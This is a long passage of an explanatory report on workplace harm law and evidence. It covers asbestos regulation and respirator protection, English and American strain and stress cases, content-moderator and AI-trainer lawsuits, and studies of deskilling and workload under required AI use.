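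The chemical industry challenged the asbestos ban as too strict, while a union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026 because no challenger had shown standing, meaning a sufficient injury of its own to bring the case. Firefighters had cited figures showing that their mesothelioma rate was twice the general population's, but according to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, the court treated their claim of increased risk as conjecture. The dismissal leaves the ban in force, but no court has ruled that it is lawful. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, noted that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on the merits.

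The American ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings. European law now requires employers to prioritize removing it, because sealing or repairing it may only postpone exposure. HSE generally advises owners to leave asbestos in place and monitor it if it is in good condition and unlikely to be disturbed. Removal exposes the workers who do it, but asbestos left in a ceiling may expose an electrician who doesn't know it is there thirty years later.

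### Isolating the dust and changing the work

Water stops many fibres from becoming airborne. Extraction works best close to the source, before the dust spreads through the room. For enclosed removal work, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2668* (2023) requires an airtight enclosure with mechanical extraction. The extraction keeps the air pressure lower inside than outside, so any leak draws clean air in instead of letting dust out.

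Employers can also restrict who enters a dusty area and for how long. Rotating staff lowers each worker's dose. If a job would give one worker 10 fibre-years, for example, dividing it equally among ten people gives each of them 1 fibre-year. This could prevent asbestosis, which generally requires a heavy dose, but if the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, the expected number of cancers stays the same. EPA forbids chlorine plants and other sites under its temporary controls from rotating staff to meet its exposure limit, and the European directive requires employers to expose as few workers as possible.

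### Exposure limits

Regulators set a maximum concentration of fibres in the air, averaged over a period of work. Most of these rules use fibres per cubic centimetre, which is the same as fibres per millilitre.

| Where | Limit, in fibres per millilitre | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| United States, general | 0.1 | 8 hours |
| United States, short-term | 1.0 | 30 minutes |
| United States, EPA's interim limit for certain chlorine and titanium dioxide plants | 0.005 | 8 hours |
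| Great Britain | 0.1 | 4 hours |
| European Union, now | 0.01 | 8 hours |
| European Union, from 21 December 2029 | 0.002, or 0.01 if the count includes the thinnest fibres | 8 hours |

OSHA's asbestos standard gives the general American figure, and its *Substance Technical Information for Asbestos* gives the short-term one. The British limit is slightly stricter than the American one because it is averaged over a shorter period. A worker who breathes 0.2 fibres per millilitre for four hours and clean air for the next four averages 0.1 over the day, which meets the American limit but exceeds the British one.

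The European limit was also 0.1 until the 2023 directive cut it to 0.01. Member states had to enforce the new limit from 21 December 2025, according to *Directive 2009/148/EC*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The 2029 change comes with a move to electron microscopes, which can detect fibres too thin for the optical microscopes most laboratories use. Countries may then either count these thinner fibres and keep the limit of 0.01, or leave them out and apply a limit of 0.002.

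None of these limits marks a safe level. The European Parliament and Council accept that scientists cannot identify one for asbestos, so their limit reflects a judgment about how much extra risk is acceptable. Forty years of exposure at the American limit would add up to 4 fibre-years, and at the present European limit to 0.4. A judge found that a dose no larger than that had materially increased Thomas White's risk of mesothelioma.

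### The arithmetic of a respirator

Each type of respirator has an assigned protection factor, the factor by which it should reduce the concentration the wearer breathes. The rating applies only if the employer has chosen a suitable model, checked its fit and trained the wearer. In air containing 1 asbestos fibre per millilitre, a respirator rated 10 should reduce the wearer's exposure to 0.1, which only just meets the general American limit and is ten times the European one. EPA's stricter interim rules would require a respirator rated 1,000 in the same air.

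The wearer also breathes unfiltered air whenever the respirator is off. If F is the protection it actually gives and w is the share of the exposure time for which the worker wears it, the share of the dust that still reaches the worker is:

w / F + (1 − w)

The table applies this to a year's work in air with 1 fibre per millilitre, which would give an unprotected worker 1 fibre-year.

| Share of time worn | Poor fit, actual protection of 5 | Protection of 10 | Protection of 1,000 |
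|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

A worker who takes off a well-fitting mask rated to cut exposure by a factor of 10 for 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift (10 per cent), while still in the dust, nearly doubles the day's dose. With a respirator rated for a factor of 1,000, the same time without it results in about a hundred times the intended dose, roughly what a colleague would receive by wearing the lower-rated mask all day. Buying a better respirator therefore achieves little if workers cannot bear to keep it on.

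### Fit and use at real workplaces

Laboratory tests have proved a poor guide to how well masks protect people at work. The best class of powered full-face mask, which British asbestos removers commonly use, must pass a laboratory test that implies a protection factor of 2,000. Robin Howie and colleagues measured the protection such equipment gave on removal sites and reported to HSE in 1996 that many wearers received far less. British guidance now assigns these masks a factor of 40.

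A tight-fitting mask has to seal against the skin, so even a day's stubble, which many men have at work, can make it leak. In a 2015 laboratory study for HSE, researchers tested disposable and half masks on male volunteers as their beards grew. Protection could fall significantly within 24 hours of shaving, though the effect varied with the wearer and the mask.

Hearing protectors have a similar record. In 1998 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a research agency, recommended discounting the noise reduction on the label by 25% for earmuffs, 50% for foam earplugs and 70% for other earplugs. Workers had been getting much less protection on the job than volunteers got in laboratory tests.

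Discomfort is one reason people take equipment off. Under American asbestos rules, a worker who needs an ordinary filtering respirator can ask for a powered one, which blows filtered air into the mask and makes breathing easier. In *Asbestos* (2025), a proposal to relax the rules on choosing respirators, OSHA said it was considering removing this right, while acknowledging that comfort affects whether workers wear their equipment. It was also considering lifting the ban on disposable masks for asbestos work.

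AIHA's *14 OSHA Rulemaking Records Reopen After Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2026) reports that OSHA's construction advisers wanted to keep the existing requirement for high-efficiency filters. Occupational Health & Safety's *Lawmakers Urge OSHA to Reconsider Respiratory Protection Changes* (2026) reports that 27 members of Congress asked OSHA in late October to withdraw the proposed changes to respiratory protection, which were not yet final. The general case for flexibility has some merit, since a loose-fitting powered hood needs no seal against the face and can suit a worker with a beard. Removing the right to ask for a powered respirator is harder to justify, because wearing a respirator for even slightly less time can cancel the benefit of a high protection rating.

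### What employers must supply and pay for

The main American rule on protective equipment, 29 CFR 1910.132, requires an employer to assess the workplace for hazards, choose equipment that suits those hazards and fits the worker, and train people to use it. OSHA also prohibits the use of defective or damaged equipment. A separate standard for respirators requires a medical evaluation and, for tight-fitting models, a fit test before first use and every year afterwards.

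For a long time, most American rules on protective equipment required employers to "provide" it without specifying who paid. OSHA settled this in 2007 by making employers pay, with a few exceptions such as ordinary safety boots that workers can also wear outside work. *Personal Protective Equipment*, a guide by the compliance company J. J. Keller, summarises OSHA's reasoning that workers who pay for their own equipment are likely to buy the wrong kind, and may use it too long or go without.

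In Great Britain, the Personal Protective Equipment at Work Regulations 1992 require employers to supply suitable equipment free of charge when they cannot adequately control a risk in other ways. Employers must also check that the equipment suits the job and the wearer, maintain and store it, instruct workers in its use, and take reasonable steps to ensure that they use it properly. Workers must use it as instructed and report any loss or defect. Separate asbestos regulations impose similar duties.

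The 1992 regulations protected only employees until 6 April 2022, when an amendment extended them to people who work under looser contracts but do not run their own business, such as many casual and agency workers. A casual labourer on a building site is now entitled to the same free equipment as an employee doing the same job. Genuinely self-employed people still have to provide their own.

### When the worker does not wear it

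An English employer may have to do more than hand out protective equipment to defeat a negligence claim. Two cases about dermatitis from glue show what else a court may expect. In *Clifford v Charles H. Challen & Son Ltd* (1951), the employer kept a protective cream in its store but not in the workshop, and the foreman had little faith in it. The Court of Appeal held the employer liable but halved the damages because the worker had known he should use the cream. In *Woods v Durable Suites Ltd* (1953), the cream was at hand and a manager had personally taught an experienced worker the precautions. The worker neglected them and lost his claim, and the court did not expect the employer to stand over him all day.

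The duty goes further when an employer can see that people are ignoring the equipment. In *Bux v Slough Metals Ltd* (1973), a foundry worker stopped wearing his goggles because they misted up, and molten metal later injured his eyes. He had told a supervisor about this, but nobody tried to persuade him to wear them. The employer was liable for failing to instruct him and enforce the rule, and the court reduced his damages by 40% for his own carelessness. Judges base such reductions on what is fair given each side's responsibility for the harm, so they do not have to calculate them from dose.

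An employer that supplied no protective equipment may still win by arguing that the worker would not have used it anyway. William McWilliams, a steel erector, fell to his death when no safety belts were available on the site. The House of Lords rejected his widow's claim in *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol & Co Ltd* (1962) because the evidence showed that he had almost never worn a belt and probably would not have worn one that day. The decision is a straightforward use of the but-for test, but the test can benefit an employer that never encouraged safe habits. It is also harder to apply to dust, because a court would have to decide whether a worker would have worn a mask through years of shifts, perhaps when nobody at the factory had ever been offered one or told why it mattered.

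American workers' compensation usually covers injured workers even if they were careless, though some states make an exception for workers who deliberately refuse to use protection. Colorado halves certain benefits if a worker's wilful failure to use a safety device caused the injury. When OSHA penalises an employer because staff were not wearing equipment, the employer can plead unpreventable employee misconduct. It must show that it had a suitable rule, told staff about it, looked for violations and acted on those it found.

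### The party who controls the work

These rules share the principle that whoever controls the work pays to make it safe. If workers had to buy their own respirators, an employer could avoid paying for dust extraction by passing a smaller cost to them. An employer that pays for both extraction and respirators has a reason to compare them properly, including the cost of the fit tests, replacement filters and supervision that respirators require over many years.

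A worker's employer does not always control the workplace. A visiting contractor, for example, can give its workers masks but cannot redesign the plant. It therefore makes sense that EPA's interim rules place the duties on the plant's owner or operator and protect anyone whose work there may expose them, including people employed by someone else.

The best objection is that a worker can sometimes prevent the harm most easily, by putting on a mask that is already there. Reducing the worker's damages handles this better than making workers pay for equipment, because the reduction depends on what the worker could reasonably have done. Barker's damages were reduced by 20% on this basis, because the precautions were up to him while he was self-employed.

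## Strain and stress claims from office work

A worker who breathed asbestos may have fibres in the lung that prove the exposure, and may develop a cancer that has almost no other known cause. A typist with a painful hand or a manager with depression has no comparable evidence that work was the cause. Both conditions are common among people whose work didn't cause them, and no test can measure past typing or deadline pressure. Strain and stress claims are a closer precedent than asbestos claims for harm from software, because software doesn't expose anyone to a toxic substance.

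### The secretary's cramp

Ann Pickford worked as a secretary for the chemicals company ICI from 1984 and typed for about half her working time. In May 1989 she complained of pain in her hands. Neither her doctor nor the company's could find a physical cause, though the company's doctor noted that the amount of typing seemed to be the problem. ICI ended her employment in September 1990. She sued over a cramp of the hand or forearm. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council, which advises the British government, lists this cramp as a recognised work-related disorder.

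Specialists disagreed about whether this cramp begins in the body or the mind. Pickford said hers was physical, but the trial judge held that she had not proved it. The Court of Appeal found for her by two to one. According to *RSI dead or alive*, an article by the trade union law firm Thompsons, the majority reasoned that the judge must have accepted that the pain was physical because he had not found it to be all in her mind.

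The House of Lords reversed that decision by four votes to one in *Pickford v Imperial Chemical Industries plc* (1998), the first repetitive strain claim to reach it, as Business Insurance's *RSI ruling favors employers* (1998) reported. A judge may find neither a physical nor a psychological cause proved. Suppose the evidence makes a physical cause 45% likely, a psychological cause 35% likely and an unknown cause 20% likely. The claimant, who argues for a physical cause, has the most likely explanation of the three. She still loses, because she has to show that it is more than 50% likely, while her employer doesn't have to prove anything.

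The Lords also held that ICI was not negligent in failing to tell Pickford to take breaks. Phone calls and meetings already interrupted her typing, and the cramp was very rare among typists. The Lords thought employers should be cautious about warning staff of a condition that nobody understood well. In Clarence Borel's asbestos case, the court treated a warning as owed to the worker. The difference makes some sense, because a warning cannot cause mesothelioma but might bring on a condition that is partly psychological. Even so, an employer can tell typists to take breaks without naming any disease.

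### Why most strain claims failed

Thompsons distinguishes conditions that a doctor can see on examination, such as a swollen tendon, from "diffuse" pain with no visible cause. Diffuse pain was much harder to prove, but claimants with a visible condition generally won if the facts about their work supported them. The Law Gazette reported, for example, that a typist at the law firm Baker McKenzie won a claim in 1994 for tenosynovitis, an inflammation around a tendon, which she said had followed three days of typing.

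In *An exploration of the social factors*, Pearce (2014) counted about 70 claims by keyboard users that had reached British courts. Fewer than half succeeded. In a wider group of judgments about arm and hand disorders, experts disputed the diagnosis in just over half the claims and the link with work in the vast majority. Pearce had been an expert witness in such cases and relied partly on lawyers and other experts to report them, so the cases may not be representative.

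Pearce points out that arm pain is so common that some clusters of cases among colleagues will happen by chance. A cluster alone therefore doesn't prove that the work is dangerous. Suppose one person in ten has arm pain at any time. An office of 20 people will have two sufferers on average, with about a 4% chance of five or more. A company with 100 such offices should expect about four clusters of that size even if the work has harmed nobody.

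The largest known British cluster was at the Financial Times, where five journalists blamed a new computer system for their pain. They lost their case in July 1998 because the judge found no fault in how the newspaper organised the work and thought their complaints were psychological.

Five part-time workers at Midland Bank had won their case a few weeks earlier, although they too had diffuse pain. They keyed in cheque details at a processing centre. The bank set each of them a target, recorded their breaks, and cut a 15-minute tea break to ten minutes. Managers urged them over a loudspeaker to work faster and encouraged teams to compete. The bank ignored changes recommended by a university and a group of physiotherapists. The judge accepted a diagnosis of regional fibromyalgia, a form of muscle pain. He saw no real evidence that the women were psychologically vulnerable, since the bank's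 own appraisals described them as enthusiastic and hardworking.

Cunningham's *Repetitive strain injury* reports that the five shared £50,000, or about £10,000 each. Pearce cites an estimate that the journalists' union spent more than £220,000 on one unsuccessful claim against Reuters. Unions seem to have stopped backing such claims by about 2000. When a case costs many times what the worker could recover, even a strong claim may never reach court, and the employer has little to fear from it.

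### Rules for screens and keyboards

Britain's Health and Safety (Display Screen Equipment) Regulations 1992 put into law much of what Pickford had wanted. Employers must assess each user's workstation, reduce the risks they find, train staff, and plan work so that breaks or other tasks interrupt screen time.

Denton Hall, a London law firm, had assessed the risks to a secretary named Fifield but filed the results away without acting on them, and it had not trained her. She developed an arm disorder after her typing increased sharply. In 2006 the Court of Appeal upheld her claim under the regulations, as LCCSA's *Denton Hall Legal Services & Ors v Kathyrn Hilary Fifield* (2006) records. The firm blamed her for not taking sensible breaks, but a Law Gazette article on the case quotes the court's answer that it was for the employer "to intervene and alter work practices if need be", because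 a busy employee may be thinking about deadlines or have fallen into bad habits.

An employer that broke the regulations was not liable for an injury the breach had not caused. In *Goodwin v Bennetts UK Ltd* (2008), the employer had broken them, but the claimant typed fairly little and her day already included enough changes of activity. The breach therefore made no difference, except after she returned to work with advice to keep her typing to a minimum. For breaches since October 2013, someone in Fifield's position can no longer sue under the regulations alone and has to prove negligence.

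Pearce argues that the regulations confuse discomfort with injury, and that assessing every computer user may persuade people that computers are dangerous. But he suggests that the rules may have helped to end the worst "new technology sweatshops". The rules could have had both effects, and helping to end the sweatshops seems worth some unnecessary worry.

In the United States, the exclusive remedy rule kept most typists from suing their employers, so in the 1990s many sued keyboard makers for failing to warn them. They rarely succeeded. In 1995 a Minnesota jury rejected a school secretary's claim against IBM. A New York jury awarded Patricia Geressy, another secretary, more than $5 million against Digital Equipment in 1996, but the judge ordered a new trial after fresh medical evidence pointed to a problem in her neck.

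In *Blanco v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (1997), New York's highest court held that the state's discovery rule for people harmed by toxic substances did not cover keyboard injuries, because a keyboard is not a toxic substance. The time limit for suing ran instead from the first symptoms or the last use of the keyboard, whichever came earlier. A typist who ignored an aching wrist for several years could therefore lose the right to sue before learning what was wrong.

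OSHA issued a general ergonomics rule in November 2000. If a worker reported a strain injury and the job involved enough exposure to a listed risk, such as more than four hours a day of steady keyboard or mouse use, the employer had to analyse the job and reduce the hazard. The employer also had to protect most of the worker's pay for up to 90 days if the injury required lighter duties or time off. OSHA estimated that the rule would cost $4.5 billion a year and bring $9.1 billion in benefits. Business groups thought the cost would be far higher and objected that the pay protection interfered with workers' compensation. Congress repealed the rule in March 2001 under a law that also forbids an agency from issuing a substantially similar one without new legislation.

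### When an employer should see a breakdown coming

John Walker managed social workers in Northumberland who dealt with a growing number of child abuse cases. He asked for more staff, did not get them, and had a breakdown in November 1986. The council promised him help when he returned the following March. The help did not come, and he broke down again that September.

In *Walker v Northumberland County Council* (1995), the High Court held the council liable for Walker's second breakdown but not his first. Before the first, the council knew he was overworked but had no reason to expect him to become mentally ill. *Claiming Damages for Workplace Stress*, a law journal article, calls this the first reported decision on a workplace stress claim. Other claims soon followed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal Stress Ruling* (2002) cites a Trades Union Congress count of 6,428 union-backed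 stress claims in 2000, up from 516 the year before.

A psychosocial hazard is a risk that comes from how work is designed, paced or supervised. In *Sutherland v Hatton* (2002), usually known as *Hatton*, the Court of Appeal set out how English judges should deal with claims for illness from such hazards. The main question is whether the employer could reasonably have foreseen that this particular employee would suffer an injury to health from stress at work. Knowing that an employee is under stress is not enough to make illness foreseeable, because most people under stress do not become ill.

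Lady Justice Hale gave several reasons for focusing on the individual employee. An employer can inspect a factory but cannot know everything about its employees' minds or home lives, and employees often hide their difficulties for fear of losing their jobs. The same work may suit one person and harm another, so the court refused to treat any occupation as inherently dangerous to mental health. Unless an employer knows of a problem, it can usually assume that an employee can cope with the normal pressures of the job.

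Foreseeability therefore works very differently for stress than it did for asbestos. A 1965 study put every British employer on notice that even light exposure to asbestos could kill, but under *Hatton* no study can put every employer on notice about stress, although illness among colleagues doing the same job is relevant. In three of the four claims the court decided, much depended on what the employer knew.

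| Employee | What the employer knew | Damages at trial | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penelope Hatton, French teacher | Her workload was normal, and she blamed a long absence on her son's illness | £90,766 | Overturned |
| Leon Barber, head of mathematics | He had taken three weeks off with depression, and said in July that he could not cope and that his health was suffering | £101,042 | Overturned |
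| Olwen Jones, administrative assistant | She was doing the work of two or three people and had sent a five-page complaint that covered her health. Her manager diverted the help meant for her | £157,541 | Upheld |

Barber then appealed to the House of Lords and won by four votes to one in *Barber v Somerset County Council* (2004). The Court of Appeal had thought the school could not be expected to act when he said nothing further after the summer holidays. The House of Lords held that senior staff should have asked about his problems when he returned from sick leave in June, and looked for ways to lighten his work. The Lords called *Hatton* useful guidance but preferred the older *Stokes* test, under which an employer must actively consider its workers' safety.

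The Lords' approach is fairer to people who are becoming ill, since they may be the least able to press their case. But the school still had to start asking only after a specific event, Barber's sick leave. The Law Gazette's *Occupational stress* reported that the Court of Appeal was still relying on *Hatton* in 2005, but Salter and Bryden's *Stressed out* describes a later ruling that judges should not apply the *Hatton* guidelines out of context.

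Under one of those guidelines, an employer that offered confidential counselling would probably have done enough. The Court of Appeal limited that guideline in *Intel Corporation (UK) Ltd v Daw* (2007). Tracy Daw had repeatedly told her managers that she had too much work. The court pointed out that only her managers could reduce her workload, and that counselling could not.

In successful claims for both strain and stress, the worker had a diagnosable illness, and the employer had seen a warning but failed to provide a particular safeguard. Midland Bank ignored expert advice, and Northumberland promised Walker help but never provided it. A claim could fail if any of these elements was missing. Pickford could not establish what her illness was. Employment Law Worldview's *UK High Court gives useful recap on liability for stress-induced psychiatric illness* describes a 2015 case in which the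 retailer B&Q accepted that work had made a store manager seriously ill, but he still had to show that his illness had been foreseeable.

### Which part of a breakdown the employer pays for

A claimant with several sources of stress need only show that the employer's breach made a material contribution to the illness. The employer may then argue that it should pay for only part of the harm, as the shipyard firm did over asbestosis in *Holtby*. In *Hatton*, the court encouraged judges to divide the damages unless the harm was truly indivisible.

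Hale's court used an American textbook's example of two companies that each spill oil into a stream. A judge can roughly divide the pollution between them, but if the oil catches fire and burns down a barn, there is no sensible way to divide that damage. The court thought that mental illness with several causes was usually more like the polluted stream than the burned barn. Another panel of the Court of Appeal doubted this in *Dickens v O2 plc* (2008), though it did not have to decide the point.

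The dispute arose again in *BAE Systems (Operations) Ltd v Konczak* (2017). Marion Konczak had complained of bullying and sexual harassment by colleagues and was already under great strain when her manager told her that women took things more emotionally than men. She went off sick and never returned. An employment tribunal held that the remark was sex discrimination and had triggered her mental illness. BAE argued that it should not pay in full for an illness with so many earlier causes.

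The Court of Appeal ruled against BAE. Lord Justice Underhill said a court must ask whether it can divide the harm, and that being able to rank the causes is not enough. If mistreatment at work makes an employee's mild depression severe, the employer may have to pay only for the worsening. Konczak had been distressed but not ill before the remark, so there was no earlier illness to justify reducing the damages.

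An employer can still pay less if the claimant might have become ill anyway. If a breakdown costs someone £200,000 in future earnings, and the court finds a 25% chance that illness would have cost them those earnings without the employer's wrong, it could award £150,000. This accounts for a claimant's vulnerability more sensibly than inventing a percentage for each cause of a single breakdown, though the 25% is also little more than an informed guess.

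### Mental injury in American workers' compensation

Most American employees with a mental injury have to seek workers' compensation, and whether they receive it depends partly on how the injury began. States generally cover depression that follows a physical injury, such as a crushed hand. Many also cover a heart attack or other physical illness caused by mental strain, often with extra conditions. States disagree most about mental illness without physical injury.

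An early successful claim of this kind concerned the pace of work. James Carter, who worked on a General Motors production line, could keep up only by taking two parts to his bench at once. His foreman criticised him for mixing up the parts when he did this, and also for falling behind. He had a breakdown in 1956, and Michigan's highest court upheld his benefits in *Carter v. General Motors Corp.* (1960), although no single event had caused the breakdown. Michigan later required such claims to arise from actual events at work, not from unfounded perceptions of them.

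For a mental injury claim, California requires a diagnosed disorder and, in most cases, proof that work contributed more to it than all other causes combined. The employee must usually have worked for the employer for at least six months, and cannot claim if a lawful, good-faith personnel decision was a substantial cause of the disorder. Florida generally gives no benefits for a mental injury due to stress alone, but makes an exception for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among emergency workers.

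California's threshold is much stricter than the English requirement of a material contribution. If work accounts for 40% of a depressive illness and a divorce for 60%, a Californian worker will usually receive nothing for the illness, whereas an English worker who proves negligence can recover at least part of the damages.

### Reviewing disturbing material

The view in *Hatton* that no job is inherently dangerous to mental health is harder to defend for jobs that involve reviewing violent or sexual material. Australia's highest court took a different approach in *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022), in which a lawyer who prosecuted sexual offences had developed PTSD. Several judges said the danger was obvious from the nature of the work, so her employer should have protected her from the start without waiting for signs that she was ill.

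Content moderators decide whether posts that users or software have flagged should stay on a website. In 2018 Selena Scola, who had done this work for Facebook in California, sued the company, saying that constant exposure to images of violence and abuse had given her PTSD. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis normally excludes trauma that a person has seen only through electronic media, but it makes an exception when the exposure is part of the person's job, which helps moderators who bring such claims.

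Scola and her colleagues worked for outside contractors, so the rule that protects a worker's own employer from lawsuits did not prevent them from suing Facebook. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle claims by more than 10,000 current and former moderators in four states. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosed condition could claim more for treatment and up to $50,000 in further damages. The settlement averaged at most about $5,200 per moderator before legal fees.

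The settlement also required specific precautions against harm from on-screen material, including weekly sessions with a mental health professional and tools that muted videos and showed them in black and white by default. The tools resemble the dust extractor more than the respirator because they reduce what reaches every moderator. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Facebook had been negligent in not providing these precautions earlier.

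Contract workers who helped train AI models brought a similar case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, in a federal court in California on 17 January 2025. Morgante's *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit* (2025) reports that they accuse Scale AI and two other companies of exposing them to traumatic material without accurately disclosing how disturbing it would be. Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content*, which describes the claims as pending, lists the alleged harms as depression, anxiety, PTSD and "moral injury", meaning lasting distress from acting against one's values. Unlike the other three, moral injury is not itself a psychiatric disorder, so it would be a weak basis for a claim on its own.

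The companies classed these workers as independent contractors. If that classification is correct, workers' compensation does not bar their lawsuit, but the companies can argue that they owed no employer's duty of care. If the workers were employees, the companies clearly owed that duty, but the exclusive remedy rule may prevent the workers from suing for negligence.

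## What is known about harm from required AI use

Research on whether required AI use harms anyone is only a few years old, and most of it concerns people who could choose how much to use AI. The number of workers required to use AI is also uncertain.

### How common it is, and how employers enforce it

Some employers openly require workers to use AI. The e-commerce company Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved (Stoller, 2026, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*). Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) cites a Washington Post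 report that some workplaces set quotas for time on AI platforms or for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure use.

Other companies have pulled back. The consultancy Kromatic says the head of Duolingo, the language-learning company, tied AI use to performance reviews in April 2025 and told staff a year later, "I'm not going to force you." HCAMag's *AI tokens are exposing what companies got wrong about adoption* reports that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use because employees were gaming it.

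Survey estimates of how many workers are required to use AI vary widely. CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) and Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026) each found that 6% of American workers had an employer that required AI use. Omni Calculator (2026) asked a looser question, and 22% of 918 employed adults said they had official AI tools they were expected to use. In a survey of 1,047 full-time professionals described by Macao News, 51% said their employer officially expected them to use AI, and another 24% felt an unofficial expectation. In a survey of companies reported by HRTech Edge, 24% required AI use in every role and 34% in some roles.

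These figures can be reconciled. A company that requires AI only in its marketing team counts towards the 34%, although most of its staff are unaffected. Some workers may also not know about the rule. *It basically underlies everything we do in HR* (Dobson, 2026) reports that half of companies that added AI requirements to non-technical roles never formally told their employees. The 6% figure is probably a fair estimate of explicit requirements in the United States, but it leaves out many people who feel they have little choice about using AI.

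Among the companies in the HRTech Edge report that required AI use, 36% reassigned reluctant staff, 35% blocked their promotion and 10% dismissed people who refused. Most (65%) also offered training or coaching.

### Grading the alleged harms

The alleged harms fall into three groups: loss of skill, heavier workload and fatigue, and psychological illness. The strength of the evidence varies, even within a group.

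| Alleged harm | Strength of evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People learn less when AI helps them | Moderate | Several randomised experiments found this, but at least one found the opposite |
| Experienced workers lose skills | Weak and mixed | One study measured a decline, and another found none after the AI was removed |
| Heavier workload | Moderate for people who check others' work | Detailed records, but from a single company |
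| Fatigue and burnout | Weak | Small differences in what workers report about themselves |
| Psychological illness | Very weak | No study of required AI use that diagnosed workers |

### A company that ordered output doubled

He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company counted merged pull requests, or proposed code changes it had accepted. The researchers analysed records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month before the target and 44.3 in April 2026.

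Colleagues normally check each change. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Careful checking did not double, however. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Software took over much of the remaining reviews, and the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%.

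Developers also seemed to work slightly more. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The rise in active days may overstate the increase in work, because someone who submits more pull requests leaves more timestamps and will appear active on more days.

The announcement itself had little measurable effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further with continued use. The doubled review load is a possible cause of harm, but the researchers had no data on whether anyone was tired, stressed or ill, so their findings don't show that it harmed anyone.

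Surveys suggest that checking AI work is a burden elsewhere too. Founder Reports found that 45% of workers, and 73% of those at companies that require AI, had fixed or redone a colleague's work that relied too heavily on AI. Companies that require AI probably produce more AI work to fix, which would explain part of the gap. In *Work AI Index*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues call the labour of making AI usable "botsitting", and argue that it takes up much of the 11 hours a week that workers say automation saves them. Their report comes from an institute run by Glean, which sells AI software to employers.

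### A year in radiation oncology

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of experienced workers who felt their skills fading. The researchers spent a year at a North American hospital system that had started using AI software to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Their 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked.

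Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly, but within a few months some clinicians were uneasy. "My intuition is rusting," said a senior oncologist, who used to sense immediately when a complex plan was wrong but now did so less often. A dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the software's suggestion. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand.

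The study is qualitative, so it cannot give a rate of skill loss. Its count of three in seven dosimetrists comes from volunteers at one hospital system judging their own ability. In an informal exercise without a control group, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to draft a plan without the software, and the dosimetrists took longer than they used to. The researchers also responded to staff concerns by adding a feature that showed how colleagues had handled similar cases, which changed what they were studying. They leave it to future studies to measure how fast skills decline and recover.

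The interviews are still useful because they describe how a decline could go unnoticed. The hospital tracked speed and plan quality, which both looked good, but did not routinely measure what staff could do without the software. Some clinicians had already found remedies, such as drafting at least one plan a week by hand.

### Endoscopists with the software switched off

Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' performance directly at four Polish colonoscopy centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, but their doctors still performed some examinations without it. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*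 (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results.

| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Share that found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Average number of adenomas found | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average number of advanced adenomas found | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |

The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients, compared with about 184 expected at the earlier rate. Inexperience cannot explain the fall, because all 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Only the drop in the share of examinations that found an adenoma was statistically significant. The fall in the average number of adenomas found could be due to chance, and detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall.

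The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter might be responsible. The share of patients who were women fell from 62% to 55%, but that should have raised the detection rate, because men are more likely to have adenomas. Workload is a more serious problem. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study did not report how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in this study.

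In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Norwegian researchers (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

| Share of examinations that found such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
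|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

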